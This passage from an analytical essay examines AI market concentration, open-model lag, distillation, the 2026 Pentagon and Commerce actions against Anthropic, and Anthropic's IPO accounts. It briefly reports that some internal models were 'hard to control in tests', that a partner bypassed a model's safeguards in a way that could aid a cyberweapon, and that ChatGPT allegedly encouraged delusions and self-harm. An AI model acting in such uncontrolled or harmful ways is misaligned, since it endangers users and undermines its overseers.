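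Narechania and Sitaraman list reinforcement learning among the methods that *increase* the advantage from user data. They mean models that keep learning from their customers, while Goldstein and Salib mean models that train on problems written by engineers. Training on engineers' problems better describes recent progress, but Goldstein and Salib admit that learning from customers could become important again. A model learning an electrician's job might have to watch real electricians at work, which would give an advantage to the developer with the most electricians as customers. Even with the newer method, a follower needs engineers to build the environments and compute for the model to practise on.

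Goldstein and Salib's remaining argument is that some market power is useful, because nobody would pay to train a $1 billion model if rivals could match it on the day it came out. They draw on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics and argued that innovation is fastest when firms face enough competition to push them but not so much that they cannot profit. Goldstein and Salib think the AI industry may be near that point, with about four companies at the frontier earning high profits for a few months before followers take them away. They would therefore leave the market's structure alone for now. They particularly oppose regulating AI like an electricity company, with one approved supplier and official standards of price and quality, because nobody knows which research will work.

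This argument accepts that the leaders earn rent but denies that they keep it for long. If the same four companies won every round, they would earn it more or less continuously, which is all that Zingales's circle of money and political power requires. Narechania and Sitaraman also warn that waiting is risky, since companies can use the time to entrench themselves in the economy and in politics.

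### Huge revenue, thin margins and power anyway

Goldstein and Salib illustrate a competitive future with a scenario they call plausible but not especially likely. World output grows by 10 percent a year and reaches $672 trillion in 2045, about six times today's level. Four AI companies have automated about 6 percent of the economy, and each has revenue of $10 trillion a year. Competition holds their profit margins to about 1 percent, like those of American grocery stores, so each earns $100 billion. As a share of the world economy, that is less than Google earns today. Investors do badly, and the gains go to everyone else unless some supplier with market power captures them.

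At 20 times yearly profit, the four companies together would be worth $8 trillion. The industry Amodei imagines has less than a tenth of their revenue but is worth $30 trillion. Competition would therefore greatly reduce the fortunes of founders and early investors.

Competition might reduce the companies' influence less than their profits. Goldstein and Salib themselves describe the companies in this scenario as immensely powerful, but don't explain why. One reason is that a company pays for lobbyists, lawyers and star engineers out of revenue, before it counts its profit. A company that spent the same share of its $10 trillion revenue on lobbying as Google did in 2014 would spend $2 billion a year. Passing that on would add two cents to a $100 bill, so the company would lose few customers even in a price war. If all four companies paid through a trade association, none would lose any customers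 to the others.

Governments would also depend on these companies for a large part of the world's work, however little profit the companies made from it. Competition would let an agency suspend one company while its customers moved to the other three, which it couldn't do with a monopolist. But the agency would find it very hard to act against all four at once, and the four would agree about many things, including lighter rules and lower taxes. Low profit margins are therefore poor evidence that a company has little influence, although higher margins would give it more to spend.

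### Why the number of developers might shrink

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025), Korinek and Vipra saw the same fierce competition but were less sure that it would last. In September 2024 they counted 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4, and many observers thought the leaders' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. They pointed out that the early markets for digital platforms looked similar. Many companies entered and lost money for years, hoping to be among the survivors. Most failed or gave up, and the rest earned monopoly rents. On this view, AI companies may be accepting low profits now for a chance at high profits later.

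The economists worry most that training costs may outgrow the market. Spending on compute for frontier models had been growing roughly threefold a year. Suppose customers pay developers $30 billion a year beyond the cost of serving them, and staying at the frontier costs $3 billion a year. The market can then support at most ten frontier developers. If training costs triple each year while the $30 billion doubles, it can support six after one year, four after two and two after three. If both triple, it can still support ten. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear which will grow faster. They suspect that rising costs helped cause three deals in 2024, in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google each absorbed much of a smaller AI company without formally buying it.

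Other advantages come with size. A developer can use a single model for copy-editing, computer code and health advice, which spreads its cost over many industries. Economists call this economies of scope. Engineers want to work where the compute is and alongside other good engineers, so a newcomer has to pay extra to hire them, and without good engineers it needs more compute. Data has also become harder to get. A 2024 survey that Korinek and Vipra cite found that 79 percent of American news sites blocked the programs OpenAI uses to collect text. Narechania and Sitaraman add that sites such as Reddit, which developers once used for free, began to ask for payment, but by then the early companies had already taken what they needed.

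Goldstein and Salib object that these analyses came before DeepSeek's success and before reinforcement learning became the main way to improve models. The objection is fair about data, and Korinek and Vipra had already said that user data was not the main source of improvement and that network effects were much weaker than on social media. It is weaker about training costs, because low-cost followers don't lower the cost of staying at the frontier, and they give the leader less time to earn that cost back.

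Free models may also help less than they seem to. Narechania and Sitaraman call them an imperfect substitute for other kinds of competition, given how the industry is organised. Someone who downloads one still has to run it on chips and cloud computing that a few suppliers control.

### How far behind the followers are

Among the models that trail the leaders, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the easiest to measure. The research group Epoch AI compares the best open and closed models on an index that combines many tests of ability. Its *Open-weight models* also lists comparisons on narrower skills. Britain's AI Security Institute has measured the gap in hacking skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

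| What the researchers compared | When | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index, Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 |
| Overall index, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 |
| Hacking skills, AI Security Institute | August 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Furniture assembly from photographs, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 |
| Hacking skills, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

Goldstein and Salib's rule of thumb, that open models match the frontier of six months earlier, fits this range well. The later rows test different skills from the first two, so the table doesn't show that the gap is growing. But it suggests followers are further behind in hacking, where Smith expects customers to insist on the best model.

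These figures may understate how far the followers lag. An analysis on LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public tests and by 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are secret. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model for a test they have seen.

A lag also doesn't measure how long a follower needs to catch up with the best model. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 matched a version of GPT-5 released 3.4 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). Both scored 51 on the paper's index, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

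Whether a lag of this length removes the profit depends on how fast the leader can sell. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $500 million a month, after running costs, until an equally good free model appears. With a lag of one month, its developer loses $500 million. With four months it makes $1 billion, and with seven months $2.5 billion. If the developer keeps releasing better models before free ones match its previous models, some customers will never have a free model as good as the one they are paying for.

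It is disputed whether most of the money comes from those customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open models had recently become good enough for many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's revenue run rate past $65 billion. That is the best evidence so far for Goldstein and Salib, because people pay a lot for this work. The newsletter Interconnects expects open models to stay close behind in coding, but in general to keep trailing the best closed models. Open models make each task much cheaper once they can do it, but by then the best closed models can do something more valuable.

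### Learning from the leader's answers

Another shortcut for followers is distillation, in which they train their own model on a leading model's answers to many questions. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho, examines how much this helps companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. That gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

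Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens of answers from DeepSeek's R1 are enough to pass on its skills to another model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But smaller student models retain less of the original's ability. On a hard mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a student with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent.

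Ho guesses from patchy evidence that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by several times, though probably not by ten. Distillation alone cannot put a follower ahead, and he thinks followers will still have to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning to get reasoning that works across many kinds of tasks. Followers also gain from copying the leaders' research methods, but the leaders can copy theirs.

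The leading developers have complained about distillation for some time. Google said that one party had prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times to learn how it works, as Fast Company Middle East reported, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

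Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the Chinese companies had narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, which is closer to Ho's estimate.

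Leaders can't stop falling training costs from helping followers, but distillation works only while the leaders sell access to their best models and fail to spot the customers who are copying them. If the American official is right, better detection or a government ban could lengthen the followers' lag considerably. A ban would also protect the leaders' rents, whatever its purpose, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether security concerns or lobbying had led to it.

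### Models that nobody outside can buy

Ho mentions a simpler defence, which is for leading companies to keep their strongest models to themselves or share them with only a few chosen customers. This was already happening by November 2026, when employees told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, 2026). The companies reportedly held the models back for safety, because they had been hard to control in tests. Some staff wondered whether future models should ever be released.

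Every lag in the table is the gap between open models and closed models that researchers could test. If a leader's internal model were six months ahead of its public one, a follower four months behind the public model would be ten months behind the internal one. Followers also can't distil a model they can't query.

A company that withholds a model gets no sales from it but can use it for research. Korinek and Vipra describe an intelligence feedback loop, in which the lab with the best internal model makes faster progress on the next one and pulls further ahead, provided that progress doesn't get harder too quickly. This is a small-scale version of the self-improvement that drives most of the runaway cases in Sytsma's model. In April 2026, Ho thought the gains from the loop were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

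Korinek and Vipra propose to counter the loop by sharing research and giving outsiders quick access to the leaders' most capable tools. If the employees who spoke to Axios are right, that would mean releasing models their makers can't reliably control. Korinek and Vipra accept that safety has to come before competition where AI poses serious dangers.

The reports do not show that either company is pulling far ahead of the other. Two rivals with strong secret models may keep each other in check, at least while they stay level. But the reports do suggest that price is a less reliable measure of who is ahead. An antitrust agency examining the market would find several companies cutting prices on models that free models match within months. It would learn nothing about an internal model that earned no revenue and had no market share.

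## The case that states keep the upper hand

An antitrust agency that watched only prices would miss a developer's secret model, but governments have other ways to restrain a company, such as sending police into the building where the model runs. The strongest reply to the pessimists is that a developer's wealth depends on things a government controls. Government-supervised banks hold the developer's money, courts enforce its contracts, and company law gives its shareholders their claim on the profits. These powers don't shrink as the company's revenue grows.

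### The levers and how fast they work

Any large company faces the powers in this table. AI developers are more exposed than most, because they sell worldwide, employ many foreign researchers and use enormous amounts of electricity.

| Lever | What officials can do | How fast | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Stop buying from a company, and sometimes bar contractors from using its products in government work | Hours | Hurts only as much as the company needs the sales |
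| Export licences | Require a licence before any foreigner gets the product | Hours, by private letter | The law covers exports, and it is unclear whether using a model online is one |
| Emergency orders | Make a company put national defence first, under the Defense Production Act | Days | It is unclear whether this could force a developer to drop its terms of use |
| Police and prosecutors | Search offices, seize equipment, arrest managers | Hours, once a judge signs a warrant | Needs evidence of a crime, and trials take years |
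| Civil courts | Ask a judge to stop a practice or award damages | Weeks for a temporary order, years for a final one | The company can appeal |
| Power connections | Refuse or delay a new data centre's link to the grid | Months or years | Stops growth, but not the models already running |
| Company and securities law | Hold up a share sale, or ask a court to dissolve the company | Immediate for a share sale, years for dissolution | Courts very rarely dissolve a working business |

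Company law gives states power over developers that need something from it, such as permission to sell shares. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so it must balance profit against the interests of the people its conduct affects. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, carries the standard cover warning that it may not sell shares until the filing takes effect. Even a record share sale therefore had to wait for the Securities and Exchange Commission. But a developer with honest accounts and a dangerous model could pass the commission's review.

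Governments also control many of the things developers have to buy. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each layer of the AI supply chain is with the index American antitrust agencies use, which adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage shares. Four equal sellers score 2,500 and a single seller scores 10,000. The use of frontier models scores about 1,150. The advanced packaging that joins the parts of an AI chip scores 8,100, the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000, and the production of gallium, a metal used in electronics, scores about 9,800.

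These inputs make up a small share of the final cost, so a developer could easily pay more for them. The risk to the developer is losing the supply altogether, and a rich company can't outbid a government that refuses to export an input. But this gives power to whichever state controls the input, which may not be the state trying to supervise the developer. China produces nearly all the gallium, and a Dutch company makes the chip-printing machines. A country that only buys access to models over the internet has much less power over developers than the United States does.

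### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The first big test of 2026 began with a contract that barred US defence and intelligence agencies from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The agencies had used Claude under those terms since 2024. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract allow "any lawful use". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed.

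On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop both limits. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without them. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the changeover. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even for non-military work. Agencies began cutting off Claude the same day.

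Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. The older law concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The other, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product to deny its function, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

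In late March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the wider ban while the case continued. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to pause the designation under the 2018 law, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic was therefore shut out of Pentagon contracts but could sell to other agencies, and defence contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work, as MeriTalk explained.

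Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, and Anthropic won on nearly every claim. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, most of which it had since stopped defending. The memo's author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. By the summer the government accepted that Anthropic could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and argued instead that a future version might be poisoned. Michael had also told Anthropic by email on 4 March, a day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" and concluded that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them.

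On 25 September the appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon would need new versions. The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law but disagreed with her about the Pentagon's motive. They thought it had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

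The third judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant the law to cover deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, took her side in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), arguing that the ruling could turn a protection against foreign spies into a means of coercing suppliers. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

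The government hurt Anthropic within hours, and the courts took months to sort out which of the government's actions were legal. But if power means getting the outcome one wants, the Pentagon's win is only partial, because it wanted unrestricted use of Claude and ended up without the model.

The case also bears on Amodei's point that Anthropic's value rose while it openly disagreed with the government. Government lawyers argued that the rise showed the company didn't need protection. Lin answered that the rise reflected her own order blocking the ban. Anthropic had said that without such an order it would lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026, and the government offered no evidence against this. So a developer that can prosper without political favour may still need the courts.

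### The Commerce Department's letter

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

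Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, whereas an agency normally publishes a draft rule and waits for comments. Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the order's breadth unprecedented.

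The two sides disagreed about why it was necessary. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a cyberweapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. Anthropic said the partner had found a few minor weaknesses that the government already knew about and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, shared. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those models.

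The legal basis looked weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export, but someone who types a question into Claude never receives the weights. Commerce had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. It could have argued that access allows distillation, but distilling a model takes a lot of work, and the rules don't treat the mere possibility of extraction as an export.

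The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Three days later, Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). On 30 June, Commerce dropped the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). A judge hardly had time to decide whether the order was legal.

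This is the best evidence that a government can overrule a frontier developer quickly. Commerce had the authority and the will to act, but not enough information or expertise to show that it was right. If the reports are accurate, officials learned of the flaw from a company that invests in Anthropic, rents computers to it and trains competing models. No independent party had established how serious the flaw was, and the federal testing centre examines models only with their developers' cooperation.

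### State governments act as well

The 50 American states hold many of the powers to oversee AI developers. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, and Florida had already sued it in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases helped users towards suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

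These suits may take years, while a letter took a whole product line off the market in an evening. But lawyers in a civil suit can usually demand internal documents and question managers under oath, so the states may learn what OpenAI knew about the risks and when, something they couldn't learn from the letter. The president also can't call the suits off.

California moved much faster against Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Several Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction zone on a freeway, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. On 11 November the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). The company says nobody was hurt. Alphabet's money did not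 prevent the ban, and neither did Waymo's safety record, which by the company's own analysis shows 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have.

Waymo isn't a frontier developer, but its case shows how a routine regulatory power works. Because California requires permits for driverless cars, officials could withdraw permission for one kind of road and leave the rest in place. Waymo continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

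### Strong states and weak oversight

Public oversight requires officials to act for the public, and they can use force without doing so. If Lin is right about the motive, the Pentagon used the powers of oversight to punish a critic. Anthropic was also restraining the government in this dispute by refusing to help with mass surveillance of Americans, partly because Amodei thought existing law did not foresee what AI makes possible.

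The Pentagon's defenders reasonably object that nobody elected Anthropic. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier which keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty the Pentagon should not have to accept. That is a good argument for finding another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon could do, but a much weaker one for forbidding every defence contractor to deal with Anthropic. If surveillance law is out of date, Congress should fix it, because a contract protects the public only until the government changes supplier.

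Coercion also affects companies that are not targeted. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal does not show that OpenAI gave in, but every developer could now see what might happen if it refused.

If such bargains became routine, they could join the interests of officials and companies. A cooperative developer would get contracts, quick permits and protection from rivals, and officials would get powerful models without awkward limits. Each would have reason to protect the other from scrutiny, and a company that misbehaved might face no penalty as long as it stayed loyal. Bargains would replace rules, and the public might never see the terms. The White House Accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments that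 companies made to the president, is a mild form of this bargaining. It becomes dangerous when legislatures and courts can't check what each side receives.

A state in this position could still crush any company it chose. It might even be stronger than before, because it would have the developers' technology as well as its own police. Hadshar warns that more government control may help officials seize power, and this is why giving the state more powers over companies is unlikely to answer that warning. Events in 2026 had not gone that far. A federal judge ruled against the administration, three appeals judges split, and state officials brought their own cases. Having these separate centres of power is a better protection against such a seizure than the strength of any one of them.

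### Why a government might not use its levers

A power that nobody dares to use does little to supervise anyone, and a developer may become too necessary to punish.

Suppose customers do $10 billion of work a month with one developer's models and could move 80 percent of it to rivals at once. Suspending the models would cost customers $2 billion a month, which would be worth it if a flaw in the models were causing $3 billion of damage a month. If the developer grew tenfold, a suspension would cost $20 billion a month, but the flaw would reach more people and might cause $30 billion of damage, so the suspension would still be worth it. If customers had meanwhile come to rely on things no rival offered and could move only half of their work, the suspension would cost $50 billion, and a sensible government would leave the flawed models running. In this example, the loss of alternatives, not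 growth alone, keeps the government from acting.

The Pentagon appears to have drawn a similar lesson. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic because, as he told its managers, he had many other suppliers, but the Pentagon still allowed itself six months to switch. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider." Some agencies still went back to Anthropic. Lin cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use Mythos in April, less than two months after Trump's order, presumably because its skill at hacking was useful to them.

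Investment also makes it harder for a government to restrict developers. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick end to the export dispute partly because a long ban on a frontier model could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. The Commerce Department would have found it harder to defend a similar order covering several developers at once, and harder still if pension funds had owned large stakes in them.

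A government power can deter companies without being used, but only if they expect officials to use it against the kind of conduct at issue. The federal actions against Anthropic gave developers reason not to refuse the Pentagon's terms, and perhaps to fix flaws when officials ask, but set no safety standard that other developers had to meet. Just Security warned that unless the government considers broader safety rules, it may be left with only secret orders to individual companies.

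A few days before the Commerce letter arrived, Amodei had asked for the government to be able to block models that outside assessors found too dangerous, with protections against political favouritism. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set standards and a process for any licensing of frontier models. Such a process would be slower than a private letter, but it could let officials restrict one dangerous use and leave the rest running, as California did with Waymo. Officials would then have less reason to hold back when a popular model went wrong.

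## Who is earning money from AI, and who controls it

Governments hesitate to restrict developers partly because investors have put so much money into them. Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess what those investors were getting in return. Then Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company must issue before it sells shares to the public. The accounts in it show that revenue from customers roughly covers the company's running costs, while nearly all the money it holds came from investors.

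### Three ways to count a profit

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier, but the company made an operating profit in only one of the first three quarters of 2026.

| 2026, $ billion | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Adjusted operating profit | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 4.7 | 3.4 | −0.6 | −1.7 |
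| April to June | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| July to September | 17.0 | 9.9 | 2.5 | −0.6 |

The revenue and operating figures come from Anthropic's filings, as Rijo reported them, and the compute figures come from Sacra, which researches technology companies. The first-quarter figures are the totals minus the later quarters, and adjusted profit is revenue multiplied by the company's stated margin.

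Operating profit is revenue minus the cost of running the business. Anthropic's adjusted figure leaves out two costs, pay in shares and non-cash charitable contributions. Together they came to about $3.1 billion in the third quarter, including a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Leaving out that charge is fair if it won't recur at that size, but pay in shares is harder to ignore, because staff would want more cash without the shares, and each new share reduces the existing owners' percentage of the company.

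The net loss also includes changes in the value of what a company owes. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 through a note that can become ten shares, when each share is worth $10. If the shares rise to $70, the note is worth $700 and the company records a $600 loss without paying anyone. The older shareholders bear the cost, because they have in effect sold $700 of shares for $100. Notes like this caused most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026. About $7.6 billion of the loss came from other items outside operations, and the small remainder was the operating loss.

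The third quarter's net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly for the same reason (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Meanwhile, Anthropic's bank balance was growing. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the nine months, because pay in shares and the donation charge count as costs but use no money. The net loss is therefore a very poor guide to how much Anthropic could spend on influence, and the cash figure is a better one.

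Anthropic also published a revenue run rate, which is recent revenue multiplied up to a full year, of about $81 billion on 31 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), the company scales up 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions, so $5 billion of usage in 28 days would count as $65 billion a year. Anthropic's actual revenue for the nine months to September was $33.2 billion. The run rate is a fair guide to the company's size that month, but customers who pay by usage can cut back at any time, and quarterly growth had already slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent.

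### What each sale earns

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying the direct costs of serving customers, not counting the cost of training the next model. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated from compute data that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44 percent in the second quarter.

That estimate came before the public filing and now looks a little low. All of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, including what it used for research, cost 48 percent of revenue that quarter. Even if all of it had served customers, 52 percent of revenue would have been left. The margin could be 44 percent only if other selling costs, such as fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude, took at least another 8 percent.

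By the same crude measure, 42 percent was left in the third quarter. Anthropic blamed the fall in its margins mainly on $5.0 billion of compute bought at short notice, which cost much more than compute under its long contracts. Competition had a smaller effect, with discounts and lower prices on new models reducing revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, or 3 to 4 percent. If the same compute would have cost, say, $3 billion under long contracts, suppliers gained $2 billion from Anthropic buying at short notice, more than three times what customers gained from its price cuts.

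OpenAI has published nothing as detailed, and PitchBook noted that it had filed its own draft prospectus confidentially. According to press reports of figures given to its shareholders, OpenAI had revenue of about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and spent $2.5 billion more cash than it took in. Anthropic's revenue in the same months was $1.2 billion. Goldstein and Salib's figures for OpenAI in 2025, $13 billion of expected revenue and perhaps $5 billion to serve ChatGPT's users, would leave a gross margin of about 60 percent before the costs of research, training and most of its staff. These figures are old for such a fast-moving industry, but they fit the same pattern, in which serving customers makes money and building the next model uses it up.

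### Where the supply chain is narrow

If suppliers can charge a developer more when it is in a hurry, they are getting some of the rent from AI. Akimitsu found that the supply chain grows more concentrated further from the customer. He measures concentration with an index of squared market shares. Dividing 10,000 by the index score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce that score.

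| Layer | Index | Same as this many equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging of chips | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |

American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is calculated from companies' market shares. AI models and cloud computing are below that line, while memory chips, chip packaging and the machines that print chips are far above it. Packaging scores 8,100 because one company does nearly 90 percent of the work.

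Concentration doesn't prove that a company can overcharge. Akimitsu cites economists who warn that a firm may have a large share simply because it is better. His index for models also measures how much people use them, not who profits. One company might handle a third of all use at low prices while another earned most of the money by selling to banks and programmers.

Still, there are good reasons to expect large profits far up the supply chain. When an irreplaceable part makes up a small share of the finished product's cost, its maker can charge much more for it without losing sales. When several companies in a chain can do this, each adds its markup on top of the others, a problem the economist Joseph Spengler described in 1950. AI developers, near the end of the chain, pay all of these markups and then have to compete for customers.

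Two suppliers to AI developers have reported higher profit margins than Anthropic. Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, made a net profit of $72.9 billion on revenue of $130.5 billion in its financial year to January 2025, a margin of 56 percent. Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of about $40 billion in 2024, or 37 percent of its revenue. Anthropic's margin in its best quarter so far was 19 percent, on the measure most favorable to it. Nvidia and Amazon earned those profits before Anthropic was a large customer.

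A cloud company's profit overstates the cash it can spare. If it builds a data centre for $50 billion and expects it to last ten years, it spends all $50 billion at the start but deducts only $5 billion a year from its profit. During a building boom, such a company can report record profits and have little cash left. Nvidia mostly avoids this problem because other companies make its chips.

### Whose money it is

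Anthropic raised far more by selling shares in November than it had ever earned. The $81.3 billion sale grew to $93.5 billion when the banks running it used their option to buy more shares, and seven companies bought another $26.0 billion privately (Anthropic, 2026). After fees, Anthropic kept about $117 billion, almost 18 times the cash its operations had produced in nine months.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the filing and still had $131 billion of it. Customers had therefore paid for most of the company's growth, and investors' money had mainly served as a reserve.

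Some of the new money came from suppliers. The private buyers were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Google and AMD had already promised almost half of the $26 billion on conditions, so the sale delivered that money sooner without adding to the total. Broadcom supplies equipment to Anthropic, offers loans to help with the rent on it, and bought about $1 billion of shares.

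Much of this money will return to the companies that provided it. Google paid about $10 billion for its new shares in Anthropic, which has promised to spend about $121 billion with Google's cloud business. A supplier that invests in its customer gets sales as well as a share of any future profit, so its investment is weaker evidence of the customer's value than a pension fund's would be.

By November, Anthropic had committed to pay suppliers $900.9 billion. About $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 2026, a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Payments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, well above the October run rate. Under some contracts, Anthropic must pay even for capacity it doesn't use.

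It is doubtful that Anthropic earns economic rent yet. If the investors who put in the first $141 billion needed a 10 percent annual return to stay, that return alone would take $14 billion a year. Anthropic's adjusted profit in the third quarter was equivalent to about $10 billion a year. This test is strict in that it counts the whole cost of research against this year's sales. A developer that stopped training new models might show a large rent until its rivals caught up.

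So far, the large sums have come from investors who expect future profits and from suppliers' profits, while developers' own profits have been small and recent. Zingales's circle of money and political power starts with a company that has rents to spend and protect, which describes the chip companies better than Anthropic. But a company can also buy influence with investors' money. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion available, including a credit line, and a $200 million political campaign would have used less than 0.2 percent of it.

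The source of a developer's money affects how long it lasts. A developer that funds itself from profits can ignore the stock market, while one that needs new investors every year or two depends on their confidence, which a government order can shake. Investors are also betting heavily on future profits. Anthropic's IPO valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), or about 150 times its adjusted profit at the third quarter's pace.

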